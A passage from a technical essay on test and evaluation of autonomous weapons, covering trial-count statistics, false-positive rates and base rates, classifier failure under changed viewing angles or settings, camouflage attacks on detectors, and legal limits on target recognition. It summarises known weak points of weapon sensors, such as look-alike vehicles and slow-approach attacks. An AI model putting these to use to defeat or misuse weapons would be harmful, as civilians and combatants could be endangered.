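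Most of the published methods come from work on self-driving cars. According to *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021), engineers fix some features of a scene and define a search space from those that may vary, such as another vehicle's speed. An algorithm picks values from this space, and the simulator runs the scenario. An adaptive algorithm then uses the outcome to choose the next values. To test a munition, engineers might set every scenario in the same village at night and vary the distance to a parked lorry with a hot engine.

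Suppose the seeker correctly rejects the lorry at 1,000 metres but accepts it as a tank at 3,000 metres. The algorithm next tests 2,000 metres. If the seeker rejects the lorry there, the change must lie between 2,000 and 3,000 metres, so the algorithm tests 2,500 next. Ten such steps locate the change to within about two metres, whereas evenly spaced tests would take about 1,000 runs to be as precise. The method assumes that behaviour changes only once between the starting points, so it could miss a separate patch of errors around 1,300 metres, for example.

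When two or more features vary, the boundary is a line or a surface. *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2019) estimates it with a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model that uses known results to predict the probability of each outcome in untested scenarios. A search algorithm can then focus on scenarios where the prediction is least certain.

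Results near the boundary are often unstable because small random differences between runs can change the outcome. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) describes a search for pairs of nearly identical driving situations on opposite sides of the boundary. The search runs each candidate pair three more times and keeps it if the difference in outcome appears at least twice. At the end, it repeats every remaining pair ten times to measure how often the difference recurs.

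A search can also keep returning to the first weakness it finds, so some methods reward variety. In *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* (2024), an adaptive method covered more of the unexplored scenarios than random sampling did. Engineers can combine a covering array for factors with distinct levels, such as the type of clutter, with a search over continuous factors, such as distance.

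The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends boundary searches partly because they show the conditions where live trials would be most useful. The team should learn more from flying the real munition near 2,500 metres, where the simulation's result changes, than from another flight at 500 metres.

Failures found this way do not give a failure rate for real encounters, because the algorithm chose scenarios for their chance of producing failures. Suppose it runs 100 scenarios, 80 of them in one region. The munition fails in 40 of those 80 and in none of the other 20, so it fails in 40% of the test runs. If only 2% of real encounters fall in that region, and the munition fails in half of those, its estimated failure rate in real encounters is 1%.

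Engineers can apply the same correction to individual scenarios through importance sampling, which weights each result by the ratio of the scenario's frequency in use to its frequency in the search. This requires knowing how often each scenario occurs in use, which in war depends partly on the enemy. If an enemy discovered the weakness and arranged for half of all encounters to fall in the troublesome region, the failure rate would rise to 25% without any change to the weapon. Adaptive search is therefore useful for finding faults, but it is a poor way to show that a weapon is reliable.

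### How many trials without a failure

To estimate a failure rate directly, testers need trials that represent the weapon's expected use. The simplest case is a test with no failures. If the trials are independent and the weapon has reliability R, meaning the probability that it succeeds in one trial, then the probability that it succeeds in all n trials is Rⁿ. A weapon with 99% reliability would get through 100 trials without a failure 37% of the time, and one with 98% reliability would do so 13% of the time. A hundred trials without a failure are therefore weak evidence that a weapon's reliability is at least 99%.

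Testers need enough trials to make a clean record unlikely for a weapon that falls short of the requirement. If C is the confidence level they want, the probability of a clean record at the required reliability should be no more than 1 − C:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since ln(R) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the smallest number of trials is:

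n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up

For 99% reliability at 95% confidence, the calculation is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the team needs 299 trials with no failures. The table also gives the number of trials needed if the test allows one failure.

| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
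| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The number of trials needed rises about tenfold each time the permitted failure rate falls by a factor of ten. Small trial programmes support only modest claims. Thirty flights without a failure show a reliability of at least about 90%, at 95% confidence. Nine runs without a failure, one for each row of the earlier test plan, show only that average reliability across those nine conditions is at least about 72%, at the same confidence.

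When a weapon completes its trials without a failure, "95% confidence" that it meets the requirement means that a weapon that failed more often than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of the same result (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). The phrase is easily misread as a 95% probability that the weapon meets the requirement. To state that probability, testers also need an estimate, made before the trials, of how reliable the weapon is likely to be.

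A zero-failure rule protects the buyer against bad weapons but rejects many good ones. A munition with a true reliability of 99.9%, a tenth of the failure rate the requirement allows, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. Under the longer test that allows one failure, its chance of rejection falls to 8%. The team has to choose between these rules before testing starts. If it plans 299 trials and extends the test to 473 after seeing a failure, a weapon with a reliability of exactly 99% has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

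These totals apply to reliability averaged over all conditions. If nine conditions are equally common, a munition that fails 9% of the time in one and never fails in the others still averages 99%. If commanders want 99% in each of the nine conditions, the team needs 9 × 299 = 2,691 trials without a failure. For all 81 combinations in the earlier example, it would need 24,219. Even the munition with a true reliability of 99.9% would have only a 7% chance of completing the 2,691 trials without a failure. Allowing one failure in each condition would raise that chance to 46% but require 4,257 trials. Few programmes could afford to fire either number of live munitions.

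### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent the conditions of use, and that the software stays the same throughout. Learned software makes all three assumptions harder to satisfy.

Trials are independent if knowing the result of one does not help predict the result of another. Suppose a team flies 23 trials a day for 13 days, or 299 in all, and within each day the tank, its location and the sky conditions stay the same. A classifier that relies on the contrast between the tank and pale sand may get all 23 right for that reason alone. If every day's trials succeed or fail together, the team has only 13 independent results, which show a reliability of 79% rather than 99%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that some statistical methods do not need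 to assume independence. But no method can add variety to the trials, so the team would do better to move the tank and change the background.

It is hard to test any weapon in representative conditions, because its reliability depends on where and how people use it. Engineers often know which stresses matter for a mechanical part, so they can test it in harsher conditions than it will meet in use. It is much harder to know which pictures will be difficult for a learned classifier. An unfamiliar pattern of shadows on a clear day might cause more errors than heavy fog. If the developer took training pictures at the test range, the weapon may perform better there than anywhere else.

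The software must also stay the same, because the formula applies only if all n trials test one system. If the munition fails on trial 200 and engineers retrain its classifier, the next flight is the first trial of a different classifier. Retraining to correct one error can change decisions about other targets, so testers can't continue counting from 200. Working out how much of the earlier evidence they can keep is a separate problem that continues after the weapon is fielded.

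Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which a constant failure rate may still be a reasonable approximation. If a simple safety component without machine learning prevents most failures and does not change, the reliability of the whole system may stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. In the munition, this component could be a fixed rule that aborts any attack outside the permitted area. The approximation is imperfect because a retrained classifier may make new kinds of errors that the rule doesn't catch, such as choosing the wrong vehicle inside the area.

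### Why testing alone cannot exclude very rare failures

A commander might accept one missed tank in 100 but want no more than one attack on a civilian vehicle in 100,000 engagements. Showing with 95% confidence that a weapon meets the civilian limit takes about 300,000 trials without such an attack, which would take 82 years at ten live trials a day.

The classic analysis of this problem comes from two software reliability researchers, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They considered software that has run for a period t₀ without failing, and an observer who knows nothing else about it. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for a further period t without failing is:

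t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is therefore 1,000 / 2,000, or one half. Some critical equipment in civil aircraft is required to fail less than once per billion hours on average. To have an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

Military systems often have less strict safety requirements than similar civilian ones because their designers must also protect them from the enemy, which calls for sophisticated technology that conflicts with simple, conservative design. A munition may therefore not need to meet the standards of an airliner. But supporting a claimed failure rate of even one in 100,000 would still take about 100,000 trials without a failure.

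Fixing faults during testing does not remove the difficulty. Testing tends to find the frequent faults first, so later repairs fix rarer ones and each improves reliability by less. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini cited from a command and control system, total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

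Engineers can plot such improvements as a growth curve and project it forward. The Department of Defense's guidebook suggests using these curves to predict when a weapon will be good enough, but warns that most of the underlying models do not account for changes in the environment. Zhao and colleagues accept similar projections for planning self-driving car tests but reject them as direct evidence of safety. Their caution makes sense for weapons too, because a bad repair can make the software worse, and a smooth curve fitted to past failures would not predict this.

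### Ways to make do with fewer trials

Engineers have three main replies to this argument, all of which use evidence beyond a simple count of successful trials.

The most direct method is Bayesian pooling. Testers start with a prior, a probability distribution for the weapon's reliability that can incorporate earlier evidence, and update it with each result. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023) reports that university researchers working for DOT&E developed Bayesian methods to combine contractor, developmental, live-fire and operational tests with simulation results.

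Suppose testers begin by treating every reliability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. They then need 298 clean trials to reach a 95% probability that reliability is above 99%, almost the same as before. If they also count 200 clean developmental trials at full value, they need only 98 new ones. If they count those 200 at half value, because the developer flew in easier conditions, they need 198. The number of new flights thus depends heavily on a judgement about how much to discount the earlier trials, and people running a programme that is short of money have a reason to discount them less.

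Zhao and colleagues propose a more cautious version. They point out that people who have to state a complete prior often add assumptions they can't justify, and that these assumptions can dominate the result when failures are rare. Their method needs only a limited statement, such as 80% confidence that the weapon fails less than once in 1,000 trials, and uses the least favourable prior that agrees with it. Earlier evidence can save many trials under this method, but only if it is strong. Starting from that 80% confidence, a tester needs 173 trials without a failure to reach 95% confidence in a failure rate below one in 100, compared with the classical 299. If the initial confidence is only 50%, the tester needs 326.

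For very rare failures, even this saving is too small. Littlewood and Strigini showed that a team that tests for only 1,000 hours can conclude that a system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure only if it essentially believed this before testing. A developer's good record does little to support such a belief. For someone with no earlier view of the developer's methods, the expected chance that the next project succeeds after ten successes in a row is 11 in 12.

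Regression reduces the need to run a separate set of trials for every condition. Testers fit one equation to the results from all conditions, so a flight at night from two kilometres contributes to the estimates for both night and two kilometres. Regression works better with measurements than with records of success or failure. If all 30 flights hit the tank, a record of hits doesn't distinguish narrow successes from easy ones, but the distance at which the seeker recognised the tank might fall steadily from five kilometres in clear air to three in rain.

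The equation is most trustworthy for factors whose effects follow known physics. Rain weakens an infrared signal in a fairly regular way, so testers can reasonably estimate performance in moderate rain from results in light and heavy rain. They have less reason to expect a classifier to change smoothly between a village with flat roofs and one with sloping roofs. If the equation leaves out an interaction between factors, it can predict good performance in a combination where the weapon fails. Regression can reduce the 2,691 trials for nine conditions, but the team still needs some flights in each condition to check the equation's predictions.

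The third reply is to test components separately and calculate the reliability of the whole. Suppose the munition fires only if its camera and its infrared seeker both classify a vehicle as a tank, and each mistakes a civilian lorry for a tank once in 100 times. If their errors are independent, both will make this mistake together once in 10,000 times. Showing a rate that low by testing the whole munition would take about 30,000 trials without an error, while showing a rate of one in 100 takes 299 for each sensor.

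Independence is again the weak assumption. Suppose instead that 2% of lorries are hard cases, perhaps because netting hides their shape and their engines are hot, and that each sensor is wrong about half of these lorries and never wrong about any other. Each sensor still errs on one lorry in 100. But even if their errors on the hard cases are independent, both sensors accept a quarter of the hard cases, or one lorry in 200 overall, which is 50 times the calculated rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program, and combining the versions improved reliability by much less than it would have if their errors had been independent. A test team therefore has to try the two sensors together on the hard cases, where testing each sensor separately is least informative.

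Faster computers have relaxed some of these limits. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that engineers could now practically simulate very long periods of operation. The value of the results then depends on whether the test equipment works correctly and the scoring software recognises every failure. If the weapon and the scoring software both mistake the same lorries for tanks, even a million simulated attacks will reveal little about the danger to civilian vehicles.

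They also said they had set no fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They suggested that when the evidence is insufficient, a less strict requirement, at least at first, could be an honest choice about acceptable risk. The munition's test team could report that 299 representative trials without a false engagement support an upper limit of one in 100 on the false engagement rate. Officials would then have to decide openly whether that is good enough for the place where they want to use the munition.

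## Measuring whether the system tells targets from everything else

To measure discrimination, a test team has to put objects other than targets in front of the weapon, count each kind of mistake, and work out how often those mistakes would happen where a commander wants to use the weapon. An upper limit of one false engagement in 100 trials is little evidence of discrimination if the range held only targets, because the weapon had nothing else to engage by mistake.

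### Counting right and wrong nominations

Suppose a drone's seeker examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are enemy tanks and 990 are cars, lorries and tractors. When the seeker classifies a vehicle as a target, it nominates that vehicle for attack. Engineers sort the results into a table called a confusion matrix. In this one, the seeker nominates 95% of the tanks and 2% of the other vehicles:

| | Nominated | Not nominated |
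|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks (10) | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Other vehicles (990) | 19.8 | 970.2 |

The fractions are averages over many groups of 1,000 vehicles.

The detection probability, or recall, is the share of real targets that the seeker nominates, here 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of other objects that it nominates, here 2%. Precision is the share of nominations that are correct. The seeker makes 9.5 correct nominations and 19.8 wrong ones, so its precision is 9.5 / 29.3, or 32%.

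Radar engineers often give the false-alarm rate per hour or per square kilometre rather than per object, because nobody can count waves or patches of hillside as separate objects. At one false alarm per ten square kilometres, a munition that searched a 10-by-10-kilometre area would produce about ten false alarms.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is the most familiar measure but a poor one when targets are rare. The seeker in the example has an accuracy of 98%, but a seeker that never nominated anything would score 99%. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook describes a similar case, a program that always predicts terrorists are not about to attack. The guidebook also warns about the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number with equal weight. Few commanders would weigh the two equally, because missing a tank is a very different mistake from attacking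 a bus.

An average over several types of vehicle can hide poor accuracy on the type that matters most. Suppose a classifier recognises nine types 99% of the time and ambulances 40% of the time. Its average over the ten types is 93%. If ambulances make up only 1% of the pictures, it classifies about 98% of all pictures correctly. The full confusion matrix also shows what the classifier mistook ambulances for. If it mistook them for lorries, the error may be harmless, but if it mistook them for armoured personnel carriers, the weapon could attack them.

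### Thresholds and calibration

Raising the threshold for the classifier's score produces fewer false positives but more missed targets. Engineers show this trade-off on an ROC curve, which plots the detection probability against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the seeker's false-positive rate from 2% to 0.1% and its detection probability from 95% to 70%. Among 1,000 vehicles, ten of them tanks, the seeker would correctly nominate seven tanks, miss three, and wrongly nominate about one other vehicle.

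When targets are rare, only the part of the curve with very few false positives is useful. If ten of 1,000 vehicles are tanks, a false-positive rate of about 1% makes about half of all nominations wrong. Two seekers can look equally good over the whole curve but differ greatly at false-positive rates below 1%. To show a false-positive rate below 0.1%, a team needs to test about 3,000 ordinary vehicles without an error, by the usual formula for trial numbers.

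A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the objects it scores at 0.9 should be targets. Testers check this by grouping objects with similar scores and counting the targets in each group. The result holds only for the mix of objects in the test. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test in which half of the objects are targets. If only one object in 100 is a target in use, only about 8% of the objects it scores at 0.9 will be targets, even if the objects look the same as they did in the test. A weapon set to fire at scores above 0.9 could therefore perform much worse in a town than on the test range.

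### Why the mix of objects decides the result

If p is the share of objects that are targets, D the detection probability and F the false-positive rate, then:

precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

With a detection probability of 95% throughout, the formula gives these results for 1,000 objects:

| Targets among 1,000 objects | False-positive rate | Correct nominations | Wrong nominations | Precision |
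|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2% | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 10 | 2% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 1.0 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.95 | 1.0 | 49% |

The first two rows describe the same seeker. On a range with equal numbers of tanks and other vehicles, 98% of its nominations are right, but on a road where one vehicle in 100 is a tank, two out of three are wrong. Test teams need many targets to measure the detection probability, but they should report it separately from the false-positive rate and calculate precision for the mix of vehicles they expect in use.

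The false-positive rate also depends on the mix of civilian vehicles. Suppose the seeker nominates 30% of tractors and other vehicles that look like tanks, but only 0.5% of the rest. If look-alikes make up 5% of civilian traffic, the overall false-positive rate is about 2%, as in the example. If their share rises to 20% at harvest time, the false-positive rate rises to 6.4% and precision falls from 32% to 13%, even though neither the seeker nor the number of tanks has changed. Readers could not predict this from the 2% average alone, so testers should report a separate rate for each kind of look-alike.

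The record of the Patriot, an American air defence system, in Iraq in 2003 shows the effect of rare targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot units engaged all nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. They also fired at two coalition aircraft, killing three crew members. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of fighting. If each sortie counts as one chance to make a mistake, the false-positive rate was about one in 20,000, yet two of the eleven targets the units engaged were friendly. The rate per observation was far lower, because some 60 Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft.

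Rarity was only part of the cause. The board also blamed Patriot's poor links with other air defence systems, and it blamed equipment for identifying friendly aircraft that had already performed badly in many training exercises. Patriot operated largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust its software. The board thought this design suited heavy missile attacks, in which most of the objects approaching a battery would be hostile. A test that simulated such an attack would have shown high precision but revealed little about how Patriot would perform in a sky full of friendly aircraft. Because of friendly-fire incidents, the US Army no longer uses Patriot's automatic mode, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026).

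### Images, tracks and engagements

Developers usually score a classifier on single images, but a weapon in use tracks the same object through many images and may attack only once. Systems with the same image score can therefore have very different engagement rates, so testers have to decide whether to count images, tracked objects or engagements.

Suppose a seeker misclassifies 2% of its images of lorries as tanks, and records each lorry for ten seconds at 30 images per second. If the errors are independent and one wrong image is enough to trigger an attack, the munition will attack 99.8% of the lorries it records. If an attack requires five wrong images in a row, the chance of attacking a given lorry falls to about one in a million. But the errors may not be independent. If one lorry in 50 looks like a tank in every image and the others never do, the munition will attack 2% of lorries under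 either rule.

The third case is the most worrying because successive images of one vehicle are usually very similar, so a large number of images can be a small sample, as with repeated flights on the same day. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested object detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage taken from only 80 videos.

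Even a low error rate per vehicle can produce a high rate of false engagements. A munition that mistakes 2% of lorries for targets has an 87% chance of nominating at least one if it passes 100 of them. If it attacks the first object it nominates and destroys itself, its precision determines its false engagement rate. If one in every 100 vehicles is a tank and the munition detects 95% of tanks, about 68% of its attacks would hit something other than a tank, unless an operator caught the error first.

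An image score can also make a detector look worse than it is. Detectors draw a box around each object, and the scoring software compares it with a box drawn by a person. Liezenga and colleagues found that some detectors scored lower because their boxes left out the barrel of a tank's gun. They note that detecting the vehicle at all may matter more in practice than drawing the box exactly.

A score per engagement also includes errors outside the classifier, such as when the software attaches a correct classification to the wrong track. Engineers can introduce more errors when they compress a large model to run on a munition's small processor, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) tells testers to consider the effects of such compression. The score that supports a decision to field a weapon should therefore come from complete engagements with the compressed model. Image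 scores still help testers find out why an engagement went wrong.

### Performance outside the training conditions

A classifier usually does best on images that resemble its training data. Published studies mostly use public data and civilian vehicles, so their figures may not apply to military systems trained on better, secret data. They still show which changes from the training data reduce accuracy most.

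One large public test uses synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed picture of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, flew a drone with this radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings: a city, a factory, woodland, bare soil and an area of sandstone. They trained ten classifiers under some conditions and tested them under others. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

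| What differed between training and test | Best accuracy of any classifier |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random split of the images) | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (the orientation of the radio waves) | 84.6% |
| Downward viewing angle: trained at 15°, tested at 30° to 60° | 43.1% |
| Setting: trained on open ground, tested in the city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Direction of view: trained on one sixth of the circle, tested on the rest | 29.0% |

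The classifiers had fewer training images in the later rows than in the first, which could explain some of the drop, but not most of it. The polarisation and viewing-angle tests both used 24,361 training images, and their best results were 84.6% and 43.1% respectively. Changing some properties of the sensor thus lowered the results much less than looking at the vehicles from a new angle or in a new place. The study did not test a change in the radar's resolution.

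Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, looked for a cause by removing the vehicles from the images. He started with MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles from the 1990s that is still the standard benchmark. A modern classifier identified 99% of the complete images correctly. When he blacked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of background, and trained and tested the classifier again, it still identified 73% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It scored 63% on Liu and colleagues' images with the vehicles removed. The classifiers could identify many vehicles from the ground around them, an ability that would be useless on a battlefield.

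Shaya also changed the setting and got similar results. Accuracy fell from 97% on new images of the training sites to 23% at other sites. When he trained the classifier on images that showed only the vehicle, accuracy at the other sites rose to 31%. The background was therefore misleading the classifier, but removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost. Liu and colleagues point to other causes, including trees and buildings that hide part of a vehicle or add their own reflections.

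Shaya also measured the effect of viewing angle while keeping the amount of training data constant. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. Testers can report accuracy for each gap from the training angles. Because a drone normally measures its own height and angle, engineers can program the weapon to hold fire when the gap is too large.

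A larger model trained on about 180,000 radar images did not solve these problems. It relied on the background more than a model first trained on ordinary photographs did, and it scored only 17% at the new sites. Shaya used only these two models in most of his experiments, so a different training method might do better. His test of removing the vehicle takes little effort, though, and a test team with access to the training data could run it before any flight.

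Ordinary cameras have similar problems. Liezenga and colleagues took detectors trained on civilian pictures and tested them on footage of tanks, armoured vehicles, civilian vehicles and people in France and Norway. They scored the detectors by average precision, which combines precision at many levels of recall and counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one closely enough. The best detector scored 29.3%. Extra training on civilian drone footage raised its score on aerial views from 18.7% to 25.8%, but lowered its score on ground views from 29.7% to 21.9%. The detectors did worst with small objects seen from the air, which is how a tank would often first appear to a loitering munition.

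The team concluded that developers still need military training data. This is plausible, but the study did not test a detector trained on its military footage, so it does not show how much such data would help. It also cannot separate the effect of snow from that of camera height, because all the ground views came from the snowy Norwegian site and all the aerial views from the milder French one. Liu and colleagues collected most of their data in dry weather. Isolating the effect of season would require filming the same vehicles at the same site, from the same height, in summer and winter.

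### Objects missing from the training data

A classifier trained on ten vehicle types will often label an eleventh type as one of the ten. Open-set recognition aims to prevent this. As *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains, a classifier should sort known objects into their classes and reject unknown ones. To test this, evaluators keep some types out of the training data, show them to the trained classifier, and count how often it labels them as targets.

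Unknown objects are hardest to reject when they resemble known ones. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, found that many methods accept such objects with high confidence, and that more powerful image models can make this worse. Their images included birds and aircraft rather than military targets, but the finding still matters for weapons because raising the confidence threshold does not protect a civilian vehicle that the system scores 0.99 as a tank.

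Shaya found the same kind of error when the training data showed most vehicle types, but not all, from the test angle. He trained a classifier on 30 types seen from that angle and ten seen only from an angle 45° away. Accuracy on the ten was 9%, compared with 22% when the classifier had not seen any type from the test angle. It mislabeled nearly 90% of the images of those ten as one of the other 30. Accuracy on the 30 was 69%, so someone who tested only those types could have concluded that the classifier worked fairly well at that angle.

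This test needs civilian vehicles that a system built to hunt enemy tanks might mistake for targets, such as tracked excavators, combine harvesters, fire engines and armoured ambulances. Testers also have to compare classifiers at the same detection probability, because a classifier can reject every unknown vehicle by rejecting nearly everything. Liezenga and colleagues could not measure how well detectors told tanks from civilian vehicles because they put tanks, cars and vans into a single "vehicle" class to suit detectors trained on civilian pictures.

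### Decoys, camouflage and disguise

An enemy can also deliberately change what the sensor detects. A decoy draws an attack to something worthless, camouflage hides a real target, and a disguise makes a target look civilian. An enemy could also make a civilian vehicle look like a target to cause an atrocity. Testers need to count the results for each kind of deception separately, because camouflage mainly makes the attacker miss a target, while making a civilian vehicle look like a target gets civilians killed.

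Test teams normally have a group independent of the developer try to deceive the weapon, and decide beforehand how much that group may know about it. They present the same object with and without the deception, at the same distances and angles. An attempt should count as a success only if the weapon recognised the unaltered object. Otherwise, the weapon's ordinary recognition failures would be counted as successful deceptions. Teams begin with computer trials because they are cheap, then use scale models and finally full-size vehicles.

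*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) describes computer trials of a camera system that protects a port from uncrewed attack boats. Printed patterns on the hull stopped the camera from detecting the boat in up to 29% of attempts, and less often when the attacker knew less about the detector. None of the 420 configurations tested made the camera label a hostile boat as harmless. This result is encouraging but limited, because the configurations are not a random sample of what an enemy might try, and nobody put the patterns on a real boat.

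Two studies with scale models reported higher rates. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% for camouflage film on a 1:18 model car, depending on the type of detector. The rates were lower than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the physical ones. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100% success with scale models 18 centimetres long.

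The second result is weaker than it looks. The researchers had so few physical images that they considered average precision unreliable. They counted an attempt as successful when the detector's confidence in the real object fell below a threshold, so a lower threshold might have produced a lower success rate. Sample size also matters, since ten successes in ten independent attempts, for example, would only support a true success rate of at least about 74%, at 95% confidence.

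These percentages should not be ranked, because the studies used different objects, detectors and definitions of success. None of the studies used a full-size vehicle, but they do show that changing an object's appearance can defeat some detectors often enough to need testing. The relevant figure for a particular weapon has to come from tests of its own sensor, at its real attack distances, against deceptions that the expected enemy can afford.

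A defence needs more than one score because it can catch every attacker by raising the alarm at everything. Reifschneider tested a defence that compares a boat's appearance with its movement. If the camera labels a boat as a pleasure craft, the system checks its speed and how fast it is approaching the port. He took recorded tracks of real civilian boats, replaced the last part of each with a simulated attack, and measured detection, false alarms and warning time for each approach.

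Among boats labelled as pleasure craft that attacked directly at 15 to 20 knots, the check on approach speed detected 94% to 95%, while a simple speed limit detected 12%. Together, the two checks raised false alarms for 4.9% of all harmless boats and 12.3% of pleasure craft. Warning time varied widely and could be as short as a minute if the boat turned towards the port late. An attacker could avoid both checks by moving slowly, but would then take at least 31 minutes to cover six nautical miles, giving defenders more time to look at the boat.

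The base rate again limits what such a defence can do. If one boat in 1,000 is hostile, a 4.9% false-alarm rate means about 49 false alarms for each real attack. That may be acceptable if each alarm only sends a patrol boat to investigate, but it would be far too many for a gun that fired automatically at every boat the system flagged.

### What images cannot settle

All these measures compare the weapon's classification with the correct one. The test team knows the correct classification for a tank because it put the tank in the test area, but the correct classification for a person under the law of war often depends on what the person is doing and why.

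Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, forbids attacks on people who clearly express an intention to surrender or whose wounds have left them unable to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. It also protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. A soldier lying still might be badly wounded or waiting to fire, and could look the same in a single picture either way. A farmer who carries shells to a gun crew may lose protection while doing so and regain it afterwards, without looking any different.

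Better detection does not show whether an attack on a person would be lawful. Liezenga and colleagues' detectors did best at finding people who appeared large in the image, but the researchers note that a human operator would have to judge the threat from any person or vehicle the detector found. Video helps more than single images because it shows behaviour. But the checks on boat movement flagged about one harmless pleasure craft in eight, and human behaviour on land is more varied.

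To test whether the system recognises surrender, testers can ask actors to raise their hands, wave a white cloth or drop a rifle, and count how often it recognises each signal at different distances and in different light. The results apply only to those signals, so they are little help in predicting how the system would treat a wounded soldier who can't signal, or a group in which some people surrender and others keep firing.

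The correct answers may also be uncertain. Lawyers disagree about when a civilian starts and stops taking part in the fighting, so testers could ask several of them to judge the same recorded scenes independently. If the lawyers agreed on only 80% of the scenes, a system that matched one lawyer's answers 95% of the time would have learned that lawyer's opinions, and its score would not show that it could apply the law.

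One proposal is to restrict autonomous weapons to narrow types of target, such as tanks, so that they never have to decide whether a person is a civilian. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended ruling out autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the others to objects that are military by nature. Tanks and incoming missiles are easier to define than human fighters, and testers can measure how often a weapon confuses them with something else.

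Critics can reply that a tank's type does not settle whether an attack on it is lawful. Both armies may use the same model, as Russia and Ukraine do with the T-72. The crew may be climbing out to surrender, or the tank may be next to a crowded bus. Patriot was defending against missiles, an unusually narrow type of target, yet it misclassified friendly aircraft and shot at them.

The restriction is worthwhile because it turns much of a legal judgement into a recognition task with a known correct answer. Some cases still require legal judgement, so a commander must also limit where and when the weapon may attack. Testers can examine some of these cases, for example by placing heated dummies around an open tank and counting how often the munition breaks off its attack.

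## From simulation to live trials

A test team could simulate an attack on a tank in the open thousands of times in a night, but stage it on a range only a few times a day. Simulated runs cost little, but they include only the effects that programmers thought to model. Most programmes therefore start in software, add real equipment in stages, and use some of their few live trials to check the simulator.

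### Six stages for one munition

Testing of the tank-hunting munition from the earlier examples might begin with a software-only simulation. The munition's control code runs on an ordinary computer, while another program supplies the images and calculates how the munition moves. Engineers learn whether the logic works and roughly under what conditions the munition's behaviour changes. Each run costs little more than computer time, although building a good simulator is expensive.

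In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the munition's real processor sits on a bench and must process simulated signals in real time. If it takes 0.2 seconds per image when hot, rather than the 0.05 seconds used in the software model, a munition diving at 60 metres per second travels nine metres farther before it reacts, which is more than the length of a tank's hull. The main costs are the bench equipment and a few sets of hardware.

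The munition then flies for the first time, but against targets that exist only as data in its computer. The wind, vibration and radio links are real, so the team learns whether the munition flies as the model predicted. The team pays for range time and may lose the munition.

Next, the team puts real tanks, lorries and decoys on the range. The munition carries no explosive and breaks off each dive at a safe height so that it can fly again. This is the first test of the sensors against solid objects in real light, and it is expensive because somebody has to supply and move the vehicles. Live-fire trials also test the fuse and warhead. They can show, for example, that the warhead explodes too early, but each trial destroys a munition and usually a target.

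Finally, ordinary troops use the munition in an exercise against an opposing force that hides, moves and jams signals. Because the exercise is not fully scripted, it can reveal mistakes that the planners did not imagine. It takes up many troops' time, and the results are hard to interpret because several conditions change at once and the team cannot reproduce them.

Teams also have to go back to earlier stages. According to *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), engineers could test traditional systems stage by stage without necessarily repeating any, but this no longer works for learned software, which can change between development and fielding. If the munition mistakes a warm barn for a tank during the exercise, engineers might recreate the barn in software, retrain the classifier and start again. When testers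 combine results from all the stages, how much weight the simulated runs deserve depends on how well the team has validated the simulator.

### How testers validate a simulator

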